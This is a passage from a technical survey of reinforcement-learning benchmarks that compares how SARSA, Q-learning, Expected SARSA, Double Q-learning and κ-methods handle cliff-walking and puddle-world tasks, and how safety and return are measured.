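Both methods end up on the edge if ε shrinks to zero over time and the SARSA agent never stops trying every action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this pair of conditions "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. SARSA's learned route therefore shifts from the upper rows to the edge during training.

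The condition describes behavior in the limit, and the change of route can take far longer than any realistic training run. With the schedule ε = 1/t, where t counts episodes, the edge becomes the better route after about 133 episodes, when ε drops below 0.0075. An agent used to the middle row can discover this only by turning right from the edge-row cell above the start, a move it now makes only when exploring, with probability 1/(4t) per visit. If it visits that cell once per episode, it will try the move only about twice between episode 134 and episode 1,000,000. The schedule satisfies the theorem because the expected number of tries grows without limit, but it grows only logarithmically.

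A designer who wants SARSA to learn the shortest route would have to reduce ε much more slowly and accept more falls during training. Q-learning, however, can learn the values along the edge while ε is still high, so reducing ε then ends the falls without changing the route.

### Versions in which a fall ends the episode

Gymnasium's current version, CliffWalking-v1, keeps the textbook layout, the rewards and the return to the start after a fall. It adds only an optional slippery mode, which is off by default. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) instead end the episode when the agent falls and give a reward of +100 for reaching the goal.

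Under these rules an agent that falls also loses the goal reward, so a fall lowers the return by nearly 200. Without discounting, this would halve the threshold for ε to about 0.004. But Forbes and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, and the detour delays the +100 by two steps, so taking it lowers the return by about 3.5 instead of 2. This almost offsets the larger loss from falling, and the threshold is again about 0.008.

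Their Q-learning agent started with ε = 1, which fell to 0.1 over 2,250 episodes and then stayed there. The agent learned the edge route, as Q-learning does in the textbook version. Episode length is harder to interpret here, because a short episode could be a quick success or an early fall.

Forbes and colleagues also tried a 4 × 50 grid with a 48-cell cliff. None of their agents settled on a stable route in 10,000 episodes. Much of the difficulty was in finding the goal at all, but at ε = 0.1 even an agent with perfect Q-values would usually fall while following the edge route. That route has 49 cells that are one wrong move from the cliff, and the chance of getting past all of them is 0.975⁴⁹, or about 29%.

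### Why chance in the environment changes the answer

In all the versions so far, each action has a fixed result, so a greedy agent that starts from the same cell with the same table takes the same path every time. If that path doesn't include a cliff cell, the agent will never fall, even if it walks next to the cliff the whole way, because only exploration could take it off the path.

If the agent can slip, this is no longer true. When an exploring agent picks down and falls, the learner updates the table entry for down, which Q-learning can ignore by choosing a different action. But when the agent picks right and slips over the edge, the penalty lowers the entry for right, the action that the edge route needs. If slips are common enough, a Q-learning agent that learns the correct values will therefore also keep away from the edge.

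Even rare slips can make the middle row the better route for an agent that never explores. If each step along the edge row slips into the cliff with probability σ, the two routes are equally good when 10 × σ × 106.5 ≈ 2, which gives σ ≈ 0.0019, or about one slip in 530 steps. Above that rate, the middle row is better. Estimating a probability this small to within 10% takes roughly 50,000 tries.

A wind would put a greedy agent at risk only if it varied unpredictably. The McGill slides include a grid without a cliff, where a wind pushes the agent up by a fixed number of cells in each column. If a steady wind like this blew towards a cliff, it would make some routes impossible, but the agent could learn exactly where each move leads and allow for it.

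### Slippery cliffs

Slippery versions of the task differ in how often the agent slips and in which direction. StFX's *Cliff Walking*, a university assignment, includes a slightly modified copy of Gymnasium's code. In its slippery mode, the agent moves in the intended direction or either perpendicular direction, each with probability 1/3. EnvPool's *toy text*, the documentation for another library of environments, lists this mode as a separate task. The agent slips less often in Bloch's noisy cliff, where it makes the intended move with probability 0.8 and moves to each side with probability 0.1. In *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, a 2026 paper that compares attitudes to risk, the agent slips only in the row beside the cliff, on 20% of its moves to the left or right.

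| Version | Chance of a fall on each step right beside the cliff | Chance of ten such steps without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium, default | 0 | 100% |
| Bloch, noisy | 0.1 | 35% |
| *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* | 0.2 | 11% |
| StFX, slippery | 1/3 | 2% |

All three slippery versions are far above the 0.0019 threshold, so the edge route is a bad choice in each of them even without exploration.

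In the version with three equally likely directions, an agent can still avoid every fall. In the edge row, it risks falling if it tries to walk along the edge, but if it chooses up, it can only move up, left or right. At the start, choosing up is dangerous because the agent may slip right into the cliff. Choosing left is safe because the agent either bumps into a wall or moves up. A policy of left at the start, up in the edge row, right in the two rows above and down in the last column therefore never leads into the cliff. It takes longer because many moves go the wrong way.

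### A cliff that depends on the weather

In the versions above, the probability of slipping stays the same throughout training. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) makes it depend on the weather. The grid has the usual 4 × 12 layout and the agent returns to the start after a fall, but the penalty is 50 and the discount factor is 0.95. The weather is clear or icy. Ice can affect the west, middle or east of the grid, and it raises the probability of slipping at six cells near the cliff. The short route is fairly safe in clear weather, but a detour through the upper rows is often better in icy weather.

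Discounting keeps the extra penalty for that detour small. The step into the goal carries no penalty in this version, so the total discounted penalty is about 9.2 for the edge route and about 10.2 for the middle route. If each of the six cells had the same chance of sending the agent over the edge, a chance of roughly half a percent per cell would justify the detour.

A neural network predicts the slip probabilities from noisy weather measurements, and a planner then works out the best route for those probabilities, so the agent does not learn by falling. Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the training data misleading. Clear weather is fifteen times as common in training as each type of ice, but every test has ice in the middle. The measurements for clear weather and for ice in the middle also come from the same distribution, so the network cannot distinguish the two.

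A network that predicts well on average will therefore tend to predict that the grid is safe, and the planner will send the agent along the edge. Zhao and colleagues compare this standard approach with methods that train the network on the quality of the resulting route. They measure regret, the difference between the value of the chosen policy and the best value possible under the true slip probabilities. In one configuration, the average regret was 14.75 for the standard approach and 7.21 for the best alternative.

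Since the agent can't tell from the measurements which weather it faces, the improvement presumably comes from choosing routes that are acceptable in both clear and icy weather. Staying away from the edge adds only a step or two when it is clear and avoids the large penalty that walking along the edge can bring when it is icy.

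## The puddle-world task in its continuous and grid forms

Cliff-walking is small enough for a table to store every Q-value exactly. A table can't do this for the early puddle-world task, because the agent can stand at any point in a square. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a 1994 conference paper by Boyan and Moore, used the task to test what happens when a fitted function replaces the table. Later researchers used it to test avoidance, and some adapted it to a grid.

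### A square with two puddles

The square has sides of length 1, and the state is a point (x, y) inside it. The agent moves up, down, left or right in steps of length 0.05, each costing 0.5, until it reaches a goal region in the upper right corner. Boyan and Moore use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the best policy has the lowest total. The lowest possible total from a point is J*(x, y). In the empty square,

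J*(x, y) = 20 − 10x − 10y.

From the bottom left corner, for example, the agent needs 20 steps right and 20 steps up, which cost 20 in all.

Boyan and Moore then add two oval puddles with a penalty for stepping through them, but don't say how large the penalty is. Every move is deterministic, and no event is rare. The algorithm knows the penalty and result of each move in advance, so it doesn't have to explore, and the only difficulty is calculating the right values.

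### Value iteration without a table

Value iteration is a standard way to calculate J* from a complete model. In its tabular form, it starts with every state's value at zero and repeatedly replaces each value with the lowest sum, over the possible actions, of the step cost and the next state's value. After m rounds, the table holds the lowest possible total cost over the next m steps from each state. Value iteration bootstraps, as TD learning does, but it covers every state and action instead of only those the agent tries.

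A square has infinitely many points, so Boyan and Moore apply the update to a random sample of them, 256 in the empty square. After each round they fit a function to the sampled values, and in the next round they use that function to get the values of neighbouring points.

They distinguish four outcomes. In good convergence, the function fits the values well in every round and ends at J*. In lucky convergence, some intermediate fits are poor but the final policy is still optimal. In bad convergence, the values settle but the policy is poor. In divergence, the values never settle, because each round magnifies the errors of the last.

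| Task | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Local weighted regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty square | lucky | diverged | good | lucky |
| Square with puddles | – | – | diverged | diverged |
| Car on a hill | – | – | good | diverged |

Boyan and Moore give no results for the entries with a dash. Local weighted regression estimates the value at a point by fitting a simple function to the samples near it. In the third task, a weak car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another.

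The quadratic result is surprising because a quadratic function can represent the linear J* of the empty square exactly. The trouble comes from the values in earlier rounds, which are flat far from the goal and slope down to zero near it.

To see the effect in one dimension, suppose the agent walks along a line of length 1 with the same steps and penalties. After five rounds, every point more than five steps from the goal has a value of 2.5. The quadratic that best fits these values gives 2.09 at the far end of the line and 2.74 about a third of the way along. The far end now has a lower estimated penalty than points nearer the goal, so the next round of updates favors walking away from the goal. Boyan and Moore describe the same process in the square, where these underestimates grew with every round until the policy was the opposite of the right one.

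Local weighted regression, which uses only nearby samples, also diverged reliably once the puddles were added, so the quadratic's need to fit the whole square with a single curve does not fully explain the failure. Boyan and Moore point out that local weighted regression could fit the correct J* for the puddles almost perfectly. Being able to represent J* is therefore not enough if the algorithm has to pass through a series of incorrect estimates to reach it.

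Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved that a wide class of TD methods converges with functions such as k-nearest-neighbour, which averages the values of the k closest samples. An average cannot magnify errors, so if one sample is wrong by 1, the average is wrong by at most 1. But a straight line through samples at positions 1 and 2 turns an error of 1 at position 2 into an error of 2 at position 3, which may be carried into the next round. Gordon later showed, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, that the weights in two popular algorithms may keep oscillating but cannot grow without limit.

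### Grow-Support

Boyan and Moore's own remedy, Grow-Support, trains the function only on states whose costs the algorithm has already checked:

1. Start the "support" set with the sampled states in the goal region, which have a cost of zero.
2. Fit the function to the support set alone.
3. For each sampled state outside the set, try every action. From the point it leads to, simulate the greedy policy under the fitted function. This simulation, a rollout, succeeds if it reaches the goal for no more than the function predicted plus a small margin.
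4. If any rollout succeeds, add the state to the set with the lowest total cost found.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set stops growing or contains every sampled state.

The values come from complete paths to the goal instead of the previous round's estimates, so errors can't build up from round to round. The set can also grow quickly where the costs change smoothly. In the empty square with quadratic regression, the set grew from 4 states to 12 to all 256 in three rounds. With puddles and locally weighted regression, it held 253 of the 256 states after five rounds, and the policy was optimal. For the car on a hill with a neural network, the set left out 50 states near a sudden jump in cost, but the policy was optimal within the set.

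A successful rollout proves that the agent can reach the goal at a certain cost, but a lower-cost path may exist. The algorithm never revises a state's value after adding it, so a state whose first successful rollout crossed a puddle would keep that higher cost. This did no visible harm in the experiments. The method also depends on deterministic moves, which let it check a path with one rollout. Boyan and Moore note that random moves would require several rollouts per check, and therefore more computation.

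### Sutton's puddles

Sutton, in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 reply with the same main title, reported good results on all of Boyan and Moore's continuous control tasks. His agent had no model and learned online from the states it visited. He also specified the puddles exactly, as all the points within 0.1 of two line segments:

- the horizontal puddle surrounds the segment from (0.1, 0.75) to (0.45, 0.75);
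- the vertical puddle surrounds the segment from (0.45, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.8).

Each step gives a reward of −1, and a step that ends in a puddle adds a penalty of 400 times the depth, which is the distance to the puddle's nearest edge. The centre line is 0.1 from the edge, so the penalty for one puddle is at most 40 per step. Moves are about 0.05 long, with random noise (standard deviation 0.01) added along both axes. Each episode starts at a random point outside the goal.

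The two puddles overlap and enclose a pocket to their lower left. The direct route to the goal from a point in the pocket, such as (0.2, 0.5), goes through a puddle. Walking straight across the vertical puddle takes the agent through depths of about 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05, for a penalty of 20 + 40 + 20 = 80. Going around its lower end takes only about eight extra steps, so the detour is clearly better.

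By the geometry above, the puddles cover about 18% of the square, so the agent starts in one in roughly that share of episodes. It then has to find the way out with the smallest total penalty, which cliff-walking never requires.

Sutton used SARSA with tile coding, also known as CMAC. He laid five 5 × 5 grids over the square, each slightly offset from the others, so every point lies in one tile of each grid. The estimated value of an action at a point is the sum of the five weights stored for that action in those tiles. An update changes only these five weights, so it affects the estimates at nearby points but not across most of the square.

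Sutton also varied λ, which controls how far corrections spread back to recent states, as in TD(λ). At λ = 1, the agent learns from the actual outcomes of whole episodes, as Boyan and Moore had recommended when they proposed rollouts. This setting gave the worst results and intermediate values gave the best, so Sutton concluded that rollouts were inferior in practice. His experiment isn't quite a test of Grow-Support, however, because his agent learned from noisy episodes that included exploration, whereas Grow-Support checks deterministic paths in a model.

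Sutton attributes his success mainly to tile coding and online learning. His experiments can't separate their effects, because he changed both at once, along with the update rule and the noise. Localised functions alone are unlikely to explain the success, since locally weighted regression failed for Boyan and Moore.

In the λ experiment, even the best settings had an average cost per episode of more than 150 over the first 40 episodes. A path that avoids the puddles takes about 40 steps from the most distant starting points and far fewer from most others. Much of the early cost must therefore have come from entering puddles, taking unnecessary steps, or both.

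Later work continued to use the task to test function approximation. *Learning sparse representations in reinforcement learning* (2019) used it and two other control tasks to study neural networks in which only a few units are active at a time. The aim was to prevent catastrophic interference, which is unrelated to the puddles and occurs when new learning overwrites old learning.

Results from different versions are not always comparable. The MushroomRL software library's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.puddle_world* follows a 2012 variant, with a default noise setting of 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.99. The larger noise makes it riskier to walk close to a puddle.

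### Two agents steering one robot

In 2019, Klima and colleagues used a grid version to study loss of control. The grid has six rows and six columns, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. Two agents jointly steer a single robot, and each controls one direction of movement:

| Agent | Direction | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | vertical | stay, move down, move up |
| Agent 2 | horizontal | stay, move left, move right, move right by 2 |

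The robot carries out both choices at once, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 joint actions, including diagonal moves. Each move gives a reward of −1. Stepping into a puddle gives −100 and sends the robot back to the start. The agents receive the same undiscounted reward and communicate freely during learning, so they can share one table of Q-values for the joint actions.

An attack takes over only one agent at a time. If it takes over the vertical agent, the horizontal agent still makes its chosen move. A cell's danger therefore depends on where the robot is heading as well as on how close the puddles are.

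This version developed from two others with harsher rules. *Learning robust policies when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018) used a 10 × 10 grid in which one agent could only move the robot right or stay, and the other could only move it down or stay. Entering a puddle brought a penalty of 1,000 and ended the episode. Because the robot could never turn back, a puddle was harmless once passed, and the learned paths could run close along its far side.

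*Towards learning to best respond when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018) kept this penalty but introduced the action sets in the table above. With a penalty of 1,000, an extra move is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of entering a puddle by about 0.1 percentage points. The 2019 version justifies less caution because its penalty is 100, which raises that threshold to about one percentage point. Its penalty and reset match those of cliff-walking.

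Both 2018 papers also plot how often the trained robot stepped into a puddle. In the 10 × 10 grid, a method with a better return sometimes led the robot into puddles more often.

### How the versions differ as tests of avoidance

| Version | Possible positions | Penalty for the danger | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyan and Moore | any point in the square | not specified | the agent continues |
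| Sutton | any point in the square | 400 × depth, up to 40 per step in one puddle | the agent continues |
| Klima and colleagues, 2019 | cells of a 6 × 6 grid | 100 | the robot returns to the start |
| Cliff-walking | cells of a 4 × 12 grid | 100 | the agent returns to the start |

An agent in full control never has a good reason to enter the danger in the two grid tasks, but it sometimes does in Sutton's square. For example, an agent passing under the vertical puddle may be about to clip the end at a depth of 0.004. Clipping it brings a penalty of 1.6, while avoiding it takes one step down and one back up, for a penalty of 2, so clipping the puddle is the better choice. Counting entries into the puddle is therefore a poor measure of avoidance here, because it gives the same weight to a penalty of 1.6 as to one of 40.

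The graded penalty also makes the danger easier to learn about. An agent that strays just over the edge of a puddle receives a small penalty, which grows as it goes deeper, so it can learn which way is out. On the grids, a cell next to a puddle or cliff gives the ordinary reward of −1, and the agent receives the penalty only when it enters the puddle or falls off the cliff.

The continuous and grid forms also fail for different reasons. Boyan and Moore's algorithm was given every cost and tried every action at every sampled state, so the divergence came from the fitted function, and more experience would not have prevented it. A table on a grid can hold the correct values exactly, so errors come mainly from too few samples or unlucky ones, like the single exploratory fall that turns SARSA away from the cliff edge.

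Sutton's agent has to enter the puddles to discover them. Its tiles are also about as wide as the puddles, so points inside and outside a puddle share some weights. If the agent learns to walk through a puddle, the cause could be too little experience or tiles that are too coarse.

Cliff-walking also offers few trade-offs between safety and path length, since each row further from the edge adds two steps. Klima and colleagues regard the puddle grid as a more expressive test because it has several paths that differ in safety and length. In a 6 × 6 grid without puddles, the robot can reach the goal in the minimum of five moves in 79 ways without bumping into a wall. Puddles block some of these paths, but the robot may still be able to choose between equally short ones at different distances from the puddles.

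Sutton's square has the same property outside the pocket. An agent starting near the bottom left corner can go all the way right before going up, which takes no more steps than passing close to the vertical puddle. An agent that ignores noise and exploration therefore has no reason to prefer either path, while one that allows for them will stay farther from the puddle.

The agent has more to learn on the puddle grid because it has more actions to choose from. Its table has up to 36 × 12 = 432 entries, compared with 37 × 4 = 148 for cliff-walking. A poor return early in training may therefore be due as much to untried actions as to any failure to avoid the puddles.

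## Measuring early and converged return

A method that learns fast may still end up with a worse policy than a slower one, so a single average over a training run can be misleading. In 2009, van Seijen and colleagues therefore measured the average return of Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA on the cliff task over both the first 100 episodes and 100,000 episodes. They fixed ε at 0.1 and plotted both averages for step sizes from 0.1 to 1. Klima and colleagues later used the same two measures, early return and converged return, for the κ methods, whose updates account for a possible loss of control.

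The early figures are averages over 50,000 short runs, totalling 5 million episodes, and the converged figures are averages over 10 long runs, totalling 1 million. The gap in episodes is therefore much smaller than the gap in runs. Ten runs are enough for a precise average if every run settles into much the same behaviour, but too few to estimate well how much runs can vary.

The early return includes the penalties from the falls that teach the agent where the cliff is. An agent whose table starts at zero has to fall once from each of the ten edge cells above the cliff, and once from the start, before every fatal move has a low value in the table. Those eleven falls lower the total return by about 1,100, which is 11 points per episode when averaged over the first 100 episodes and about 0.01 when averaged over 100,000.

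A small step size leads to more falls during learning. At α = 0.1, the first fall from a cell lowers its entry for moving down only from 0 to about −10. Once the entries for the other moves drop below that, the greedy action is to step off the cliff again. At α = 1, the first fall lowers the entry to about −100, so one fall per cell is enough for the agent to learn to avoid that move.

### How the three methods ranked

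| Method | Early return | Converged return |
|---|---|---|
| Expected SARSA | highest at every step size, with its best value at α = 1 | highest, and the same at every step size |
| SARSA | best at a step size below 1 | close to Expected SARSA only at α = 0.1, and below its own early return at large α |
| Q-learning | best at a step size slightly below 1 | the same at every step size, but lower than Expected SARSA's |

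Q-learning's converged return is low because its agent keeps exploring on the edge route, where the average return is about −47, compared with −18 on the middle row. Van Seijen and colleagues conclude from the flat curves that Q-learning and Expected SARSA converged long before the end of the run. If learning had taken up much of the run, the smaller step sizes would have had lower average returns.

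On the cliff-walking task, SARSA reaches a good converged return only with a small step size α, which makes its early return poor. Expected SARSA avoids this trade-off because α = 1 gives its best early return without lowering its converged return.

### Why Expected SARSA can use a step size of 1

A step size below 1 helps average noisy targets, but Expected SARSA's targets have no noise on the standard cliff. For the step from column 4 to column 5 of the edge row, the target stays at −10.75 until the entries for column 5 change, so a step size of 0.1 would only slow learning.

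The extra variance in SARSA's targets has a simple formula, which van Hasselt derives in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Without discounting, and with only one possible next cell s′, it is

Σ π(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′)² − [Σ π(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′)]²,

where both sums run over the actions a′. This is the variance of the Q-values in the next cell, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. It is large when the values lie far apart and the agent explores a lot.

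In column 5 of the row along the cliff edge, the greedy values are −7, −9, −9 and −113, and the formula gives about 274 at ε = 0.1. One row up, the values are −8, −8, −10 and −10, and the formula gives about 0.2. Nearly all the benefit of Expected SARSA therefore comes from the cells where a random move can be fatal.

The environment itself adds noise when the cliff is slippery, so at α = 1 both Expected SARSA and Q-learning would overwrite a good estimate after a single slip.

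### Why SARSA gets worse with more training

A converged return below the early return is odd for a learning method. The first 100 episodes make up only a thousandth of the long run, so the low average must come from later episodes that are worse than the early ones. Van Seijen and colleagues explain that SARSA's Q-values diverge at large step sizes. The policy improves on random behaviour at first, but the growing errors then ruin it. The convergence proof for SARSA doesn't rule this out, because it requires the step size to shrink.

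They don't say where the divergence comes from. Three features of the update on this grid probably contribute.

One factor is how quickly the agent forgets a fall. At α = 0.1, an exploratory fall in column 5 makes the agent turn away from the edge at column 4 for roughly the next 640 visits. At α = 1, one ordinary update restores the old value of moving right, so the agent returns to the edge after about 40 visits. The slower recovery at a small step size is an advantage because the edge is a bad route for an agent that explores.

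Errors also spread further at a large step size. The target after the fall is 106 below the old estimate. At α = 0.1, the entry for column 4 drops by 10.6, the next entry updated from it by about 1.1, and the one after that by about 0.1. At α = 1, each of these entries drops by the full 106. A single fall can therefore distort entries many cells away, including some on the safe rows, because the error spreads each time the agent chooses a move whose entry is already distorted.

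Losses can then add up because a fatal move sends the agent back to the start. The target for that move is −100 plus the entry for the agent's next move from the start. If that entry has its correct value of −13, the target is −113. If an earlier accident has already lowered it to −115, the target is −215, and a later exploratory step can copy that value to a neighbouring cell, from which it can eventually reach the start. At a small step size, the many ordinary updates in between would outweigh such an error, but at α = 1 each update replaces the old value completely, so the error lasts until the agent next makes that move.

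### A rerun with Double Q-learning

Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, repeated the comparison with Q-learning and several of its variants, but without SARSA or Expected SARSA. Maximization bias arises because Q-learning's target uses the highest estimated Q-value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. For example, if four actions are all worth 0 and their estimates are −2, −1, 1 and 2, the maximum is 2.

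The variants deal with this in different ways:

- **Double Q-learning** keeps two tables. It picks the best next action with one table and takes that action's value from the other.
- **Weighted Q-learning** averages the Q-values, weighting each by the estimated probability that it is the highest.
- **Self-correcting Q-learning** also relies on two tables.
- **TE-Q-learning**, one of Waltz and Okhrin's own methods, runs a statistical test on each action and averages the values of those that are not significantly worse than the best. At a significance level of 0.5 it is the same as Q-learning, and lower levels include more actions.
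- **KE-Q-learning**, their other method, replaces the yes-or-no test with weights that fall smoothly as an action looks worse.

Their grid is ten columns wide and five rows high, with eight cliff cells and a shortest route of 11 steps. They used the same ten step sizes as van Seijen and colleagues. The early return is the average over 100 episodes and 5,000 runs, and the long-run return is the average over 50,000 episodes and 5 runs. They ran everything twice, once with ε fixed at 0.1 and once with ε = 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far.

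In the first 100 episodes, TE-Q-learning and KE-Q-learning were the least sensitive to the step size. Double Q-learning and self-correcting Q-learning did much worse at a step size of 1 than at smaller ones. Waltz and Okhrin suggest that a step size of 1 makes methods with two tables unstable because each update replaces the old entry outright.

Double Q-learning can undervalue safe steps near the cliff. Each update changes one of its two tables, chosen at random. Suppose the agent falls from an edge cell and only table B records the fall, so B has −100 for moving down while table A still has 0. The next time the agent steps along the edge into that cell and the update goes to A, the algorithm selects down because it has the highest value in A, but takes that action's value from B. Adding the step's reward of −1 gives a target of −101. With a step size of 1, A now has −101 for a harmless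 step.

The error can recur until the agent falls from the same cell again and the fall is recorded in A. If the table to update is chosen by a fair coin flip, the agent needs an average of three falls per cell before both tables have an entry, compared with one fall for a learner with a single table.

In the long run with ε fixed at 0.1, the order changed. Double Q-learning and self-correcting Q-learning did better than Q-learning and slightly better than the other variants. Their higher return is hard to interpret as better learning, because all these methods try to learn the values of the greedy policy, and the best greedy route is along the edge, where an exploring agent does badly. The agents using these two methods probably spent more of the run away from the edge because they underestimated the values there.

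A separate experiment supports this reading. Waltz and Okhrin ran each method for 3,000 episodes with a shrinking step size, averaged over 500 runs, and tracked the highest Q-value in the start state, which should be −11. Double Q-learning's estimate was far too low. Q-learning's estimate was higher than the other methods', but on this grid the difference need not come from noise, because in a deterministic task with only negative rewards, a table that starts at zero approaches the true values from above.

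In that experiment, weighted Q-learning, KE-Q-learning and TE-Q-learning at a significance level of 0.05 achieved the highest returns. In later tests on simplified Atari games, Waltz and Okhrin found that the least biased estimates did not always produce the best return. A good score on either average is therefore weak evidence that the Q-values are accurate.

### What happens when exploration fades

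With ε = 1/√n(s), the long-run differences between the methods were close to zero, because the agents had almost stopped exploring.

An agent that walked the edge route of this grid throughout the run, visiting each cell on it about once per episode, would pass through nine cells that are one wrong move from the cliff. With ε fixed at 0.1, it would fall about 0.26 times per episode, or 12,800 times in 50,000 episodes. Under the fading schedule, it would fall about 1,000 times, with half of those falls in the first quarter of the run.

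The schedule is riskier at first than a fixed ε = 0.1. In a cell's first 100 visits it produces about 19 random moves, compared with 10 at the fixed rate, and the totals are equal only after about 370 visits. The long-run average does not show this early risk, but an experimenter who stopped after 100 episodes might reject a schedule that prevents more than nine in ten of the later falls.

The gap between Q-learning and Expected SARSA in the 2009 results depends on keeping ε at 0.1 for all 100,000 episodes. A real system might do this if it has to keep adapting. If exploration can stop after training, a large part of the converged return reflects a risk that the finished system will not face.

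### What the two averages leave out

Return mixes steps with falls, so −113 on the textbook cliff can mean one fall and a 13-step route, or 113 steps without a fall. Since a fall counts as −100 and any other step as −1,

return = −(number of steps) − 99 × (number of falls).

The average number of falls can therefore be calculated from the average episode length and the average return. At ε = 0.1, a trained agent on the edge route takes about 15 steps per completed episode, including the steps it repeats after falls. A trained agent on the middle row also takes about 15, so the whole difference between their average returns of −47 and −18 comes from falls.

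Both averages also score the agent while it explores, although Q-learning's route is better once exploration is off. To cover both cases, van Hasselt reports three scores in his experiments on two mazes and a car that has to climb a hill: the average reward over all of training, over the last 5% of training steps, and for the greedy policy after training. The second score also addresses a smaller flaw in the converged return, its inclusion of the early episodes.

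On the cliff task, his scores would need to average reward per episode rather than per step. An agent that never falls gets −1 per step, whether it takes 13 steps or 113. The per-step average therefore measures only how often the agent falls, whereas return also reflects the length of the route. That average is about −3.1 for the exploring agent on the edge and −1.2 for the one on the middle row.

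The early episodes have little weight in a 100,000-episode average, but the average can still hide changes later in the run. If a SARSA agent averaged −20 over the first half of a run and −120 over the second, its converged return would be −70, the same as for an agent that stayed at −70 throughout. A plot of return over time would distinguish the two agents, as would the average return over the last 5% of episodes.

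Averaging over runs hides the worst ones. Suppose that 99% of runs have an early return of −60 and the remaining 1% have −1,060, which is about ten more falls per episode. The average is −70, only slightly worse than if every run had −60, but a user who gets one of the bad runs would see about a thousand extra falls in the first 100 episodes.

A small standard error doesn't rule this out, because it measures how precisely the average is known. With 50,000 runs, a standard error of 0.5 is compatible with a standard deviation of about 112 between runs. The long experiments have too few runs to reliably include rare failures. If one run in a hundred goes badly wrong, ten runs have less than a 10% chance of including such a run, and five runs have about a 5% chance.

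### Scoring safety apart from reward

Two well-known benchmarks from the late 2010s added a second score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave each of its small grid tasks a performance function, which the experimenter uses to judge the agent. The agent never observes this function and learns only from the reward. In one task the agent has to move a box out of its way. The reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, but the performance function also penalizes pushing the box into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it.

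Measuring performance separately from reward exposes an agent that earns a high reward by doing something the designer forgot to penalize. It would add little on the cliff, where the reward already penalizes every fall. Leike and colleagues use the same function for reward and performance in the tasks that most resemble the cliff, in which the agent has to avoid lava or water. Their lava task tests avoidance by changing the layout after training, so that the route the agent learned is no longer safe.

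*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym, which comes closer to the kind of measurement that cliff walking requires. Simulated robots move around obstacles and hazards, and each step produces a reward for the task and a separate cost for unsafe contact. The benchmark reports the trained agent's average return and average total cost per episode. It also reports the cost per step over the whole of training, which measures the danger the agent met while learning.

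In the cliff-walking task, this would mean a reward of −1 for every step and a separate cost of 1 for every fall. The two exploring agents would then have nearly the same return, about −15, but costs of 0.32 and 0.026 per episode. An experimenter could compare them without first deciding that a fall is as bad as a hundred steps.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues kept the separate cost signal in Safety-Gymnasium, their 2023 successor to Safety Gym. Not all new work on the cliff uses a separate signal. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured regret on their icy version. Regret is a difference between two returns, so it mixes steps and falls just as return does.

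Even when falls are recorded as a separate cost, that cost is usually reported as an average across runs. A thousand runs with one fall each have the same mean cost as a thousand runs in which one has a thousand falls and the rest have none. An experimenter has to report the distribution across runs, or at least the worst run, to distinguish the two cases.

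## Building a possible loss of control into the update

Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA learn about danger only from steps the agent has taken, so they don't prepare it for failures of control that begin only after deployment. The κ methods of Klima and colleagues instead compute the value of the next state as though, with a probability the designer sets in advance, something other than the agent will choose the action there. Unlike REASA, these methods don't need a simulator with an adjustable failure rate.

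### More than one possible controller

The target keeps its usual form, r + γ × (value of s′), and only the value of s′ changes. Klima and colleagues suppose that one of several controllers picks the action in each state. One controller is the agent's own policy π, and the others might be an attacker or a broken motor. If controller σ is in charge in state s with probability p(σ | s), and it picks action a with probability σ(s, a), the value of the state is

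V(s) = Σ p(σ | s) [Σ σ(s, a) Q(s, a)],

where the outer sum runs over the controllers and the inner sum over the actions. Klima and colleagues call this rule the κ-operator.

In the simplest case there are two controllers, the agent and an attacker, and the attacker takes over with the same probability κ in every state. The attacker picks the action with the lowest entry in the agent's own table, so the learner doesn't need a second table to predict what the attacker will do. Applied to Q-learning, the rule gives

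Q(κ): V(s) = (1 − κ) max Q(s, a) + κ min Q(s, a),

and applied to Expected SARSA it gives

Expected SARSA(κ): V(s) = (1 − κ) Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a) + κ min Q(s, a).

The agent uses the minimum only to calculate the target. During training, it still explores ε-greedily and never deliberately carries out the attack.

### One update beside the cliff

The edge-row cell in column 5 of the cliff grid has greedy Q-values of −7 for right, −9 for up, −9 for left and −113 for down. With ε and κ both at 0.1, the methods assign this cell the following values.

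| Method | Calculation | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −7 | −7 |
| Expected SARSA | 0.925 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−131) | about −9.8 |
| Q(κ) | 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−113) | −17.6 |
| Expected SARSA(κ) | 0.9 × (−9.75) + 0.1 × (−113) | about −20.1 |

The target for stepping right from column 4 is one lower in each case, so it is −18.6 for Q(κ). If the old entry for that step is −8 and α is 0.1, the first update lowers it to −9.06 and the second to −10.01. The entry for moving up from column 4 is −10, so the greedy agent turns away from the edge after two updates. Expected SARSA needs 13 updates to produce the same change, assuming that nothing else in the table changes. SARSA may need only one, but that update depends on an exploratory fall.

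The Q(κ) agent can learn to turn away from the cliff without ever losing control to an attacker, but it must first have fallen off. The value of −17.6 depends on the −113 in the table, and a table that starts at zero contains no such value until the agent has stepped off the cliff from that cell. Before then, the minimum is the entry for some harmless action, and the κ term adds almost nothing.

### Random failures and worst-case failures

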